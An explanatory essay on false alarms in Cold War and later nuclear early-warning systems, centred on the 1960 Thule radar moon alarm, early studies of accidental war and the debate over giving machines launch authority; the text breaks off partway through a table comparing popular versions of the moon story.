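# False Alarms in Nuclear Early-Warning Systems and the Case Against Letting Machines Launch

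## What does an early-warning system do, and what is launch authority?

A nuclear early-warning system is the network of sensors, computers, communication lines and command posts that detects and reports a missile attack. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first such systems during the Cold War, and the United States and Russia still operate them. Since 1960, these systems have several times reported attacks that were not happening. Nobody launched a nuclear weapon in response, and these false alarms have become the standard argument for having a person, rather than a machine, decide whether to fire back.

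A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening, whether the error comes from a sensor, a computer, a communication line or an operator. The opposite error is a missed attack, in which the system fails to report a real attack or commanders do not believe the report. Launch authority is the power to order the firing of nuclear weapons.

Early warning gives bombers and airborne command posts time to take off, and gives leaders the option of firing land-based missiles before they are lost. Carter (1985) noted in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* that the United States could hardly prepare its society for attack in the 10 to 30 minutes that missiles take to arrive. He thought the most important use of warning might be the record it leaves of the attack's size and nature, which a president could hardly reconstruct after the warheads had landed.

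### From satellite to president

Much of what the public knows about the American warning chain comes from an investigation by two US senators into false alarms at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack on North America. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes the path a warning takes. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, gives times for the steps.

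Suppose the Soviet Union launches an intercontinental missile in 1980. A satellite detects the infrared radiation from the burning motor within seconds. A ground station's computer compares the signal with those of earlier Soviet launches, an operator checks the result, and the station sends a message to the command posts. A "quick look" report arrives in the first 30 seconds. A fuller report, with the probable launch point and direction, follows within about two minutes. The computers take another half minute to classify the event as a threat or not.

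Warnings went to four command posts: NORAD, under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate center in Maryland. The satellites and the coastal radars that looked for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four. Every other sensor sent its data only to NORAD, which analyzed the data and passed on the results. SAC could therefore have two displays of the same submarine attack, one directly from the sensors and one from NORAD's computers, and the difference between them mattered a lot in 1980.

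At NORAD, staff call the sensor sites to ask whether their instruments show the same thing. Other offices check the object against a catalog of more than 4,000 objects in space, look for solar activity that could mimic a launch, and ask intelligence staff about scheduled tests. NORAD's commander then states high or low confidence that the threat is real. If the warning has not been ruled out by then, it goes to the president by conference call.

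An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to cross between the two countries. From that, Marsh subtracts the time each step takes: 2 minutes for the first report, half a minute for the computers' evaluation, 3 to 7 minutes for a second kind of sensor to detect the missile, half a minute for NORAD's assessment, and 3 to 6 minutes to carry out a launch order. That leaves the president 14 to 21 minutes to decide. For a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight, the same subtraction leaves 3 minutes at best, and in most versions no time at all.

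Even the figures for the intercontinental missile seem to overstate the time available, because they leave out the time needed to find and brief the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated three to seven minutes for the decision. That estimate comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, excerpted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

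### Two kinds of sensor

The second detection in Marsh's sum reflects a rule that engineers call dual phenomenology, under which two kinds of sensor relying on different physical effects should confirm an attack. The American system used infrared and radar. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared detector, but it gives no radar echo moving along a missile's path. The moon or a dead satellite may return a radar echo, but neither has a burning motor for an infrared detector to pick up. Both errors are very unlikely to happen at the same moment and point to the same attack.

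The rule delays confirmation, because a radar on the ground cannot detect a missile until it has climbed into the beam. The main radars belonged to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with stations in Greenland, Alaska and Britain. According to Marsh, they could detect an intercontinental missile within 10 minutes of launch. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, a computer scientist's survey (Borning 1987), gives 15 minutes, about halfway through the flight. For a missile fired from a submarine, confirmation may come too late to help anyone decide whether to launch. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, in War on the Rocks, describes a more recent pairing of infrared sensors with sensors that register nuclear explosions. Together they can confirm an attack beyond reasonable doubt, but only after a warhead has exploded.

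Dual phenomenology eases the trade-off between false alarms and missed missiles that every warning system faces. Suppose software flags every infrared source brighter than some threshold. Some glints of sunlight are as bright as missile plumes, so lowering the threshold catches fainter missiles but also flags more glints, while raising it excludes glints but misses some missiles. As long as the two brightness ranges overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors. Hart and Goldwater called the search for the right balance a continuing problem.

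Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but makes real launches harder to confirm. In an invented example, each sensor gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100 and misses 1 real launch in 100. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm on the same day only once in 10,000 days. But at least one sensor misses about 2 real launches in 100, and a commander who insists on agreement will hesitate over those. Independence matters as much as the number of sensors. Two sensors that feed one computer share that computer's faults, so an error there can show a command post an attack that neither sensor detected. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Staff can catch such an error by checking with the sensor sites.

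Where to set the balance is a policy choice, and the US military has made it differently for different missiles. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 order from US Strategic Command, SAC's successor. Newer orders may have replaced it. According to the order, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but can never bring it to zero. Commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed when the threat is short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad. For an attack on the United States, the order requires "unambiguous" warning, which Hayes doubts is achievable in practice. To guard against slips, the theater system requires an operator to take two separate actions to release a missile report, though the site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis.

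### The conference calls

A detector tuned to miss nothing continually produces signals that people have to sort. In the American system, they did this by telephone, at three levels.

The lowest-level conference was the Missile Display Conference, held among the duty officers of the command posts. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979, about matters such as harmless launches and repositioned sensors, and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980, they counted 2,159 and 69. NORAD resolved nearly all such cases before anyone senior had to decide anything, so it would be a mistake to read these totals as false alarms. Marsh criticized earlier modelers for doing roughly that.

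If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, the next step was a Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started measures to protect the forces. Hart and Goldwater listed four from 1979 and 1980. An old rocket body falling out of orbit caused one, test data in the live computers another, and a bad chip a third. The fourth came after Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in training and the predicted path of one looked unusual. The sensors had correctly detected the launches, but it was unclear where the missiles were going.

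The third level, the Missile Attack Conference, would have brought in the president. As of October 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

### Who may order a launch

Only the president could authorize the launch of a Minuteman, the main US land-based missile, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Formally, as Carter explained, the authority belonged to the president and the secretary of defense, together with their deputies or successors, because the system had to keep working if an attack killed the president or the secretary. Some top commanders also held advance instructions. They were to wait for confirmation of an attack before acting, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which draws on the former launch officer Bruce Blair.

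SAC's commander could send bombers into the air on warning alone. That was a much smaller power than launching missiles, which cannot turn back, because the bombers would fly to holding positions and return if no attack order came. Hart and Goldwater also wanted to keep the job of judging whether an attack was under way separate from that of responding to it, and found nobody in the Defense Department who disagreed.

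How much a president would rely on the warning system depends on the launch posture. Under ride-out, a country absorbs the attack before retaliating. Warning still helps to save bombers and leaders, but the explosions themselves confirm that a war has begun. A false alarm therefore wastes fuel and puts crews under stress, but does not trigger retaliation. The posture works only if enough weapons and commanders survive. Missile submarines suit it because they are hidden at sea and so need neither quick warning nor quick orders.

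Launch on warning means firing missiles in response to sensor reports, before any attacking warhead has exploded. The policy became more attractive as missiles grew accurate enough to threaten fixed silos, because an attacker gains little by hitting silos that are already empty. But the sensor data are the only evidence of an attack at that point, and if people believe a false alarm and launch, they start a nuclear war.

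Launch under attack is harder to define. In its simplest sense, it means firing while an attack is in progress. The National Security Archive found that the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it exactly as they defined launch on warning, as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. SAC used the term for a launch delayed until the attack was confirmed, but not until it had caused massive destruction. Borning found the same split among civilian authors. Some required reports of actual explosions, while others required only agreement among redundant sensors. Waiting for explosions is at least conceivable. Carter pointed out that submarine missiles would strike the United States 10 to 20 minutes before the more accurate missiles aimed at the silos, so satellites able to detect explosions could confirm the attack while the silos were still intact.

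War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* cites a State Department fact sheet that denies the United States has a launch-on-warning doctrine, in reply to critics who describe the U.S. posture as launch under attack. Whether that denial reassures readers depends on how they define launch on warning.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 study for Congress, concluded that the United States could make the sensors and communication links for a prompt launch almost impossible to destroy or disrupt, but could not guarantee that competent leaders would always be able to use them in the few minutes available. This difficulty, rather than the hardware, was the main obstacle to a prompt launch, and it is why people are tempted to hand more of the work to machines.

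### How much the machine does

A computer can take part in this process to very different degrees, and it helps to set them out as a scale.

1. The machine detects. A satellite registers a hot plume and sends a signal.
2. The machine assesses. Software merges reports from several satellites, calculates where the missile will land and labels it a threat or no threat. American computers did this by 1980.
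3. The machine recommends. It goes from "this is an attack" to "this is what to do about it," and a person accepts or refuses.
4. The machine starts preparations. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of missile attack. A person gave the order, but a number on a screen was enough to require it.
5. The machine fires. This is machine launch authority, in which a computer's output starts a launch without a person's decision.

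Real proposals do not always fit a single step on the scale. The physicist Richard Garwin, whose plan Borning discusses, wanted the response to a massive attack worked out entirely in advance. About 50 missiles would be launched, possibly unarmed until a coded command armed them in flight, and the president would only have to judge whether a massive attack was under way. The Soviet Perimeter system came closer to the automatic end of the scale. As the National Security Archive describes it, if contact with the leadership failed and nuclear explosions had occurred, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos.

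In the American system of the 1980s, letting a computer launch missiles on its own would have required new wiring as well as a new policy. Marsh stressed that the warning computers only reported and evaluated, while a completely different computer system controlled the launch procedure. Few people proposed to let a computer fire on its own, and hardly anyone objected to satellites that detect launches. Most of the historical dispute was about how much a person really decides when they have a few minutes, see only what the computers have processed, and follow a plan that somebody else wrote years before.

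Both sides of that argument cite a few incidents. Borning gives the date of the first incident in the table, Hart and Goldwater investigated the June 1980 alarms, and Postol (2022) examines the last incident in *Route to Armageddon*.

| Date | System | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 5, 1960 | BMEWS radar at Thule, Greenland | Radar echoes from the rising moon produced a report of a massive missile attack. |
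| November 9, 1979 | NORAD computers | Simulated attack data entered the live warning system. |
| June 3, 1980 | NORAD communications equipment | A faulty chip put false missile counts into messages to other command posts. |
| June 6, 1980 | NORAD communications equipment | The fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. |
| September 26, 1983 | Oko, the Soviet early-warning satellites | The system reported US missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. |
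| January 25, 1995 | Russian early-warning radar | A Black Brant XII research rocket from Norway set off an alert. |

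## What happened when the Thule radar detected the moon in 1960?

On October 5, 1960, the new BMEWS radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the rising moon, and NORAD's equipment in Colorado showed the highest level of missile alarm. Officers there and at SAC judged the alarm false. Two official histories agree on these facts, and each gives the incident about a paragraph. Ray wrote *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* for the Air Defense Command, which took over the Thule radar from its builders in 1962. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* for the Defense Department. Most of the dramatic details in popular versions come from other sources, and some are wrong.

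### A radar in its first week

The Air Force first asked for missile-warning radars in 1955 but shelved the idea because of the cost. It revived the plan within weeks of October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, its first satellite. At Thule, contractors built four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. The antennas sent out radar beams in two flat fans, 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile climbing from the Soviet Union would cross the fans, and a computer would estimate the missile's path and landing point from its measured position and speed.

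The original design also included tracking radars, which could follow a single object. Ray lists reducing false alarms among their functions. Thule was supposed to get three, but because of a spending limit it had none in October 1960. Builders finished the first one in July 1961.

Thule had reached what the Air Force called initial operational capability only days before the alarm. The contractor, RCA, had not finished calibrating and testing the equipment, and the site did not count as automatically operable until January 30, 1961. There was also no second sensor to consult, so dual phenomenology was not yet possible. The Alaskan station began operating in 1961 and the British one in 1963, and the first operational infrared warning satellite reached orbit in 1971.

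### The alarm at NORAD

NORAD's display at Ent Air Force Base in Colorado Springs could show where missiles had come from, where they would land, how many minutes remained until the next impact, and an alarm level. On October 5 the alarm level rose to five, the highest at the time, but no impact predictions followed. Both official histories connect the missing predictions with the decision to treat the alarm as false. A missile follows a fixed arc once its motor stops, so a computer that has measured real missiles should be able to predict roughly where they will land.

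The moon's slow climb was another clue. Ray reports that echoes appeared in the lower fan first and in the upper fan 20 minutes later, although Wainstein and colleagues mention only one fan. A missile would have crossed from one to the other in about a minute. But this clue came too late to be of much use in a real emergency, because BMEWS was expected to give as little as 15 minutes of warning, and warheads might have landed while an officer waited to time the climb.

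Gene McManus, a technician at Thule, gave a fuller account in *BMEWS* (1996). He wrote that returns from the moon swamped the computer and sent thousands of threat warnings to NORAD, even though their angles and speeds did not fit those of a real threat. The speeds would have been far off, because the Earth's rotation carries Thule toward the rising moon at about 0.1 kilometers per second, while an intercontinental missile travels at several kilometers per second. If McManus is right, the volume of echoes drove up the alarm level while the computer found no believable trajectory, which would explain how NORAD could have a top-level alarm but no impact points.

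McManus is less reliable on events in Colorado. He says staff shut the doors of Cheyenne Mountain for several hours, but NORAD had not yet moved into the mountain.

### Why the moon seemed close

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, *c*, about 300,000 kilometers per second, so an object at distance *R* returns an echo after 2*R*/*c* seconds. That is 0.02 seconds for a missile 3,000 kilometers away and 2.56 seconds for the moon, at its average distance of 384,400 kilometers.

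The radar does not wait that long before sending another pulse. Dozens more go out while the first is still on its way to the moon and back. If all the pulses are alike, nothing in the echo shows which pulse produced it, and the computer matches it with the most recent one. This works only for objects close enough for the echo to return before the next pulse leaves. With *f* pulses per second, the limit is

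*R*ᵤ = *c* / 2*f*

which engineers call the unambiguous range. An object beyond it appears at a false distance, equal to the remainder when its true distance is divided by *R*ᵤ.

Stone and Banner describe another radar for watching missile tests, which sent 50 pulses per second and therefore had an unambiguous range of 2,998 kilometers. The distance to the moon is 128 times that range, plus about 670 kilometers. The radar would have sent 128 more pulses before the moon's echo returned. The echo would have arrived 0.0044 seconds after the last of them, as if it came from an object 670 kilometers away.

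Thule's radar must have pulsed more slowly, because it had to reach farther. Wainstein and colleagues give its range as some 3,000 miles, or 4,800 kilometers. An echo from that distance takes 0.032 seconds to return, which limits a simple pulsed radar to about 31 pulses per second. Neither official history gives the pulse rate, and the moon's apparent distance depends heavily on it. At its average distance, the moon would appear to be 4,660 kilometers away at 30 pulses per second, but 1,900 kilometers away at 29. The moon's real distance also varies by more than 40,000 kilometers over a month, many times the unambiguous range. A popular account, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, puts the apparent distance at 3,500 kilometers. That is possible, but nobody can check it without the pulse rate and the moon's distance at that hour.

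A radar built to find missiles could detect the moon because the moon's size more than makes up for its distance. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, and the moon's distance is about 80 times the radar's stated range of 3,000 miles. An object as far away as the moon should therefore return an echo some 40 million times weaker than it would at 3,000 miles. But the moon's disk covers about 9.5 trillion square meters, whereas a warhead might reflect like an object of one square meter. Even if the moon returns only a few percent of the energy that hits it, its echo is thousands of times stronger than that of a warhead at 3,000 miles.

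### The "99.9 percent"

Borning wrote that the NORAD system had indicated a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent." Wright (2015) repeated the number in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, a post on the Union of Concerned Scientists blog, and it has become one of the best-known details of the case.

The origin of the "99.9 percent" figure is unclear. For the incident as a whole, Borning cites a New York Times report of December 8, 1960, a Reader's Digest article of April 1961 by J. C. Hubbell, and Edmund Berkeley's 1962 book *The Computer Revolution*, without saying which of them supplied the figure. Neither official history gives a percentage. Ray lists the main things the NORAD display could show, and a probability of attack is not among them. Today I Found Out describes level five as meaning near-certainty that the radar had detected missiles. The figure was therefore probably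 someone's description of the top alarm level, not a probability that the computer had calculated.

Even a calculated reliability figure would not have shown how likely a particular alarm was to be real. Suppose engineers find that ordinary interference sets off a level-five alarm on only 1 day in 1,000, and call the alarm 99.9 percent reliable. The chance that a particular alarm is real also depends on how often attacks happen. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, false alarms outnumber real ones by 100 to 1, and a level-five alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. The engineers' figure would also cover only the kinds of interference they had thought to test, so it would leave out the moon if they had never considered it.

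### Doubtful details

Nobody seems to know how many missiles the system reported. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives the number as dozens. Time, reviewing a television re-creation from the Kennedy years, reports more than a hundred unknown objects, and Commonplace Facts (2025) reports nearly a thousand missiles. The official histories give no number. The radar swept its beams back and forth every few seconds, so the moon could have produced many reports, and the totals may count different things.

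The names of the officers on duty also come from the popular accounts. Commonplace Facts identifies Colonel Robert Gould as the acting commander at NORAD. Today I Found Out says that Gould reached Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, who became suspicious. It also claims that a level-five alarm gave Slemon the authority to order a retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union, which is hard to believe because SAC, not NORAD, controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

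Both popular accounts also mention that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Officers may well have doubted the alarm for that reason, since a leader would be unlikely to order an attack on a country while he was in one of its largest cities. But the official histories do not mention Khrushchev, and the missing impact points would have been reason enough for doubt.

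Another supposed reason for doubt, the small number of Soviet missiles, is weaker. Today I Found Out says US intelligence knew of only four Soviet intercontinental missiles, too few for the attack on the screen. But the planners of BMEWS had worked from an estimate that the Soviet Union could launch 100 by 1960. An officer who remembered that estimate would not have found a hundred missiles absurd, though a thousand would still have seemed so.

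Accounts differ most on how people reacted. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a Danish peace chronology, quotes a book by Marc Ian Barasch in which aircraft scramble, crews fuel missiles and officers have their fingers on buttons. Barasch calls the Greenland radar "White Alice," which was the name of a communications network in Alaska, and this error casts doubt on the rest of his account. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of RCA's BMEWS manager, Brainerd Holmes, describes bombers poised on runways. In that version, a telephone call gets Holmes out of bed in New Jersey, and he works out from a description of the signals that they must be coming from the moon.

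Holmes may have made the diagnosis, but he probably wasn't in bed at the time. The moon was a day past full, so it would have risen over Thule no later than about sunset, when it was still afternoon in New Jersey. Barasch's account has other problems, but it does put the alarm in the afternoon.

Wright noticed the same split between versions in which officers calmly check the system and versions with a "sense of panic." The calm version has better support. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80* (2012), relying on Wainstein and colleagues, concludes that staff quickly realized the report was false. Official historians may have had some reason to make NORAD look calm, but their explanation fits what the equipment could and could not show, and the missing impact points are central even to the television version.

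### The repair, and what the specification left out

Engineers had a reliable fix within a few weeks, according to Wright. McManus describes a device called the "Moon Gater," which changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half. Operators switched it on whenever they expected the moon to rise in one of the radar's sectors. A missile's echo returned within about 0.03 seconds, almost always before the next change. The moon's echo took 2.56 seconds, so the receiver had changed frequency at least once before the echo arrived. Unless the receiver had returned to the original frequency, it did not pick up the echo. The frequency changes left the receivers slightly out of tune, and warning lights in the control rooms turned yellow, but moon echoes no longer reached the computer.

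The radar equipment worked as designed. The transmitter sent its pulses, the moon reflected them, and the receiver detected the echo. Even with every component replaced, the system would have raised the same alarm at the next suitable moonrise. The mistake was in the specification, which states what the system should do in each situation it might meet. Borning classified the case this way in 1987, and computer scientists emphasized it in their arguments against launch on warning.

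The designers had considered natural causes of false alarms. In 1957, the Air Force required them to reject signals from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. It was also publicly known that the moon reflects radio waves. The Naval Research Laboratory had found in 1951 that it could bounce signals off the moon between two points on Earth. In January 1960, eight months before the Thule radar began operating, The New York Times (1960) reported that the Navy had publicly used this method to send a picture of an aircraft carrier between Washington and Hawaii. Apparently nobody had connected the moon's reflections with the design of the warning radar.

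The moon was the first of several sources of false alarms that BMEWS had not been designed to handle. Ray describes false reports that investigators traced to vehicles driving near the antennas and to signal generators that technicians used when servicing the receivers. These reports appeared in only one fan, and NORAD's staff did not overreact to them. The site fitted the vehicles with interference suppressors and confined the generators to screened rooms. Then satellites and their fragments began setting off alarms in both fans, at Thule and in Alaska. The system could not reliably tell satellites from missiles until engineers modified it in July 1961.

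## How did early studies of accidental war use false alarms?

Analysts were studying the risk of nuclear accidents by 1957, three years before the moon set off the alarm at Thule. They worried first that a bomb might explode in a plane crash or that someone with access to one might set it off. They discussed false alarms mostly through hypothetical cases about seagulls and meteors. The Thule alarm was a real case, and within three months the British philosopher and disarmament campaigner Bertrand Russell was citing it in the press.

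### Bombs before warnings

In 1957, Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, considered how much risk of an accidental explosion the military could accept. Hellman explains in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* that, under Sandia's rule, the expected number of American deaths per year should be comparable to the toll of natural disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes. Hellman does not endorse the rule. To use invented figures, suppose natural disasters kill 500 Americans a year and one bomb exploding near a city would kill 50,000. The rule would then allow a 1 in 100 chance of such an explosion each year. If the explosion also set off a war that killed 100 million people, the rule would allow only a 1 in 200,000 chance, and nobody had a way to measure a chance that small.

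Fred Iklé was an analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank. Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, proposed putting locks on the weapons and making more use of environmental sensors, which keep a weapon from arming until it has gone through the conditions of real use, such as a missile's launch. In a later recollection, reprinted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), Iklé wrote that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon with no lock. He had also recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls. Iklé recalled that General Curtis LeMay heard of the study and ordered the Air Force to carry out every recommendation.

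LeMay's orders cannot have settled the matter, because Sandia was still recommending a two-man rule and coded controls in an October 1961 report. The National Security Archive (2022), which published the report, lists the four dangers it covered: spontaneous equipment faults, faults caused by the environment, accidental human actions and deliberate unauthorized use. The second and third were a delicate subject. When Sandia's managers presented the environmental sensors as "goofproofers," Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

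None of this work dealt with warning systems. RAND's *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* came closer to the subject. It considered the political and military consequences of one bomb going off, including one that an enemy had set off to look like an American accident. The danger then depends on how governments interpret the explosion, and a false alarm poses the same problem without an explosion.

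### Accidents and decisions

The economist Thomas Schelling made the most careful argument about false alarms in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), a month before the moonrise false alarm at Thule. He complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might begin. His main point was that an accident or a false alarm can lead to war only by triggering a decision, so governments should try to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents.

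Schelling made the argument in words, but it fits into one line of algebra. Let *F* be what a country would lose in a war that it starts, *S* what it would lose in a war that the enemy starts, and *p* the chance that the enemy is about to attack. Striking first costs *F*. Waiting costs *S* if the attack comes and nothing if it does not, so *pS* on average. A leader who cares only about limiting the country's losses will strike when

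*p* > *F* / *S*

A false alarm raises *p*, the leader's estimate of the chance of attack. Suppose the harm from striking first, *F*, is 60, and the harm from being struck first, *S*, is 100 because a surprise attack would destroy most of the country's missiles. The leader then strikes once *p* exceeds 60 percent. If the missiles are in submarines or hardened silos, being struck first is not much worse than striking first. With *S* at 63, the leader would need to be about 95 percent sure of an attack before striking. The enemy can work this out too, so it has less reason to fear a hasty attack or to make one.

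Schelling therefore distinguished a force that is prone to accidents from one that is prone to accidental war. Critics said keeping armed bombers in the air all day made accidents more likely. Schelling accepted this for the sake of argument, but replied that a country with bombers safely in the air has less need to react to an ambiguous warning. He thought better radar gave less protection, because a leader with 15 minutes' warning still has to choose between starting a war by mistake and losing the weapons by waiting.

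Schelling also saw that an alert could continue after its cause had passed. If both countries go on alert, each may be afraid to stand down first, and further false alarms become more likely while they wait. He wanted the two sides to plan in advance how to stand down together, perhaps with observers that each could invite to inspect its forces.

In *Accidental War*, a 1962 New Left Review article, Goldstein and Miller were much less confident that planning would help. They began by saying there were no experts on the subject, only people who read newspapers and RAND reports with more or less imagination. About 50 known weapons failures had produced no nuclear explosion. Some readers concluded that the safety techniques worked, while others doubted that such an enormous arsenal could stay safe for 20 years or more.

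Goldstein and Miller expected the probability of accidental war to multiply as the arsenals grew. Schelling had already objected to this kind of reasoning because part of a military budget pays for protecting, controlling and communicating with the weapons. His argument is stronger. More weapons mean more chances for something to go wrong, but Goldstein and Miller had no data on how often a fault would lead to war, and they conceded that nobody could quantify it. By the mid-1960s, Brodie judged accidental war possible but less probable than some people supposed, in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a RAND paper on which Iklé had commented.

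Between them, these writers described five routes to disaster:

- A mechanical failure sets off a weapon. Sandia's engineers wrote that spontaneous faults should never be "assumed to be negligible."
- A person makes a mistake. Goldstein and Miller thought fallible human judgment a likelier cause of war than a defective weapon.
- A warning system reports an attack that is not happening. Schelling used the example of birds or meteors on a radar screen.
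- Someone uses a weapon without permission. Iklé's locks and two-person rule were mainly for this case.
- One side takes precautions, and the other side mistakes them for preparations to attack.

The early studies treated false warning mainly as a problem of ambiguous radar signals and frightened leaders, and paid little attention to the computers that processed the signals. Iklé and Sandia were concerned with the weapon and the people handling it. Schelling mentioned the popular feeling that machines were taking over, but he used the electronic computer only as a standard of speed, which a human leader might be "too indecisive, or too wise" to match. Goldstein and Miller listed mechanical failure but gave more weight to judgment. Yet at Thule a computer had turned radar echoes from the moon into reports of missiles.

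### Russell and the campaigners

Russell (1960) wrote about the moon alarm in *Mistaken Identity at Thule*, a letter to the Guardian. He wrote it around December 24, about two weeks after The New York Times reported the incident, and the paper printed it on December 30. Perkins (2014), in *Accidental Nuclear War and Russell's "Early Warning"*, thinks the letter may contain the earliest actual case of this kind that Russell mentioned in public.

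Seven weeks later, Russell (1961) used the alarm in *Civil disobedience* to justify breaking the law in protest against nuclear weapons. The New Statesman published the article but noted that it disagreed with his assumptions and tactics. Russell wrote that the moon had been mistaken for Russian missiles "at least once" and geese "repeatedly," and that such errors had nearly led to disaster several times. He then attacked the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, for announcing that there would be no war by accident.

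Russell seems to have attributed the false alarm caused by geese to the wrong warning system. According to the Council for a Livable World, an arms-control campaign group, geese set off the Distant Early Warning Line, an Arctic chain of radars, in the 1950s, and operators mistook them for Soviet bombers. The first radar of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) had been operating for less than five months when Russell wrote. His apparent mistake made the record of false missile alarms look longer than it was.

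For expert support, Russell referred "optimists" to a 1960 Mershon Center study by a committee at Ohio State University. It was published as a book in 1962, *Accidental war: Some Dangers in the 1960's*, and Russell wrote the introduction. According to Perkins, the study cites many examples of the danger, and Russell relied on it again in 1963, when John Fischer, the editor of Harper's, accused him of being misinformed about fallible radar and short warning times. The study was a better answer to Fischer than the moon story alone because it came from a university committee and covered more than one incident.

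Russell's other authorities were weaker. The game theorist Oskar Morgenstern had written that nuclear war was significantly more likely than not. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow had said that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. Russell admitted that both statements included deliberate war, so neither was an estimate of the chance of accidental war alone. No nuclear explosion occurred in war or by accident in the ten years after Snow's prediction.

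The physicist Edward Teller told Russell in a television debate in February 1960 that he was "very greatly exaggerating" the danger. Perkins argues that later research proves Russell right, citing the accidents in Eric Schlosser's 2013 book *Command and Control*. That research shows that officials concealed many accidents, but most of the cases Perkins describes are crashes, fires and dropped bombs. They support Iklé's worry about the weapons better than they support Russell's claim about radar.

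### The official answer

Officials argued that the safeguards had worked, and they made this case most fully about a later alarm, on November 24, 1961, which the military kept secret for four months. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) described the incident in the Washington Star. Before dawn, during a crisis over Berlin, SAC's headquarters in Omaha lost contact with BMEWS. The officers knew that an attacker might destroy the radars first. They tried to call Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered his alert bombers to taxi to their runways. Communications came back after just over four minutes, and there had been no attack.

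Pentagon officials stressed that Power had only put his forces in position. If he had sent the bombers into the air, they would have turned back unless they received a second order. Commanders would have had at least two hours to look for other signs of attack, and the president would have had to decide. Fryklund wrote that any one of these checks would have prevented a mistaken strike. He presented the moon alarm as an earlier success for the same safeguards and reported that SAC had again stopped "well short of an accidental war."

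The argument is somewhat convincing for bombers but much less so for missiles, which can't turn back. The episode also undermined confidence in backup systems. SAC had several lines to Colorado so that one failure could not cut them all, but the lines ran together at one point, where the failure occurred. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, in a list of 20 nuclear mishaps, says that a motor had overheated at a relay station. The military learned of this common-cause failure only when it happened, much as it had learned about the moon.

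The alert also tested Schelling's argument about airborne bombers, and together with a later accident it gave both sides of the dispute about airborne alert some support. In the Foundation's account, SAC radioed a B-52 flying near Thule, and its crew contacted the radar station and reported that no attack had taken place. The crew's report helped to prevent a hasty decision. But in January 1968 another B-52, on a flight to watch over the Thule station, caught fire and crashed nearby with four nuclear weapons aboard. The weapons' conventional explosives went off without causing a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion, the Foundation points out, could have cut off Thule and looked exactly like an attack.

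One reason the Pentagon gave for keeping the 1961 alarm secret was that the public might "mistakenly" think the country had gone to the brink of war. The secrecy made it hard to dispute that this would be a mistake. In early 1961, newspaper readers could know that a new radar had registered the moon as an attack and that no war had followed. They could conclude that a warning system could fail in a way its designers had not expected and that Macmillan's assurance was stronger than anyone could justify, but not that the world had nearly been destroyed, as Russell implied, or that the safeguards had a comfortable margin, as officials implied. To judge either claim, they would have needed to know what the officers saw, what they were authorized to do and why they disbelieved the alarm. Because the officials had that information and Russell did not, the burden of proof should have been on the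 officials.

### How the moon story changed

With so little published detail, writers had plenty of room to fill in the rest. These five versions show the range:

| Version | What the radar reported | How close the response came to war |
|---|---|---|
| CBS re-creation from the early 1960s, described by Time | More than a hundred objects | Officers think of advising Washington to retaliate |
| Fryklund, 1962 | One missile | SAC responds quickly but stops well short of war |
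| Marc Ian Barasch's book, quoted by Det danske Fredsakademi | A "swarm" of blips | Aircraft take off and crews fuel missiles |
| *Brightness Falls from the Air*, 1990s | More missiles than the Soviet Union owned | Air crews all over the world prepare to scramble |
| Commonplace Facts, 2025 | Nearly a thousand missiles | A Canadian officer must decide whether to start World War III |

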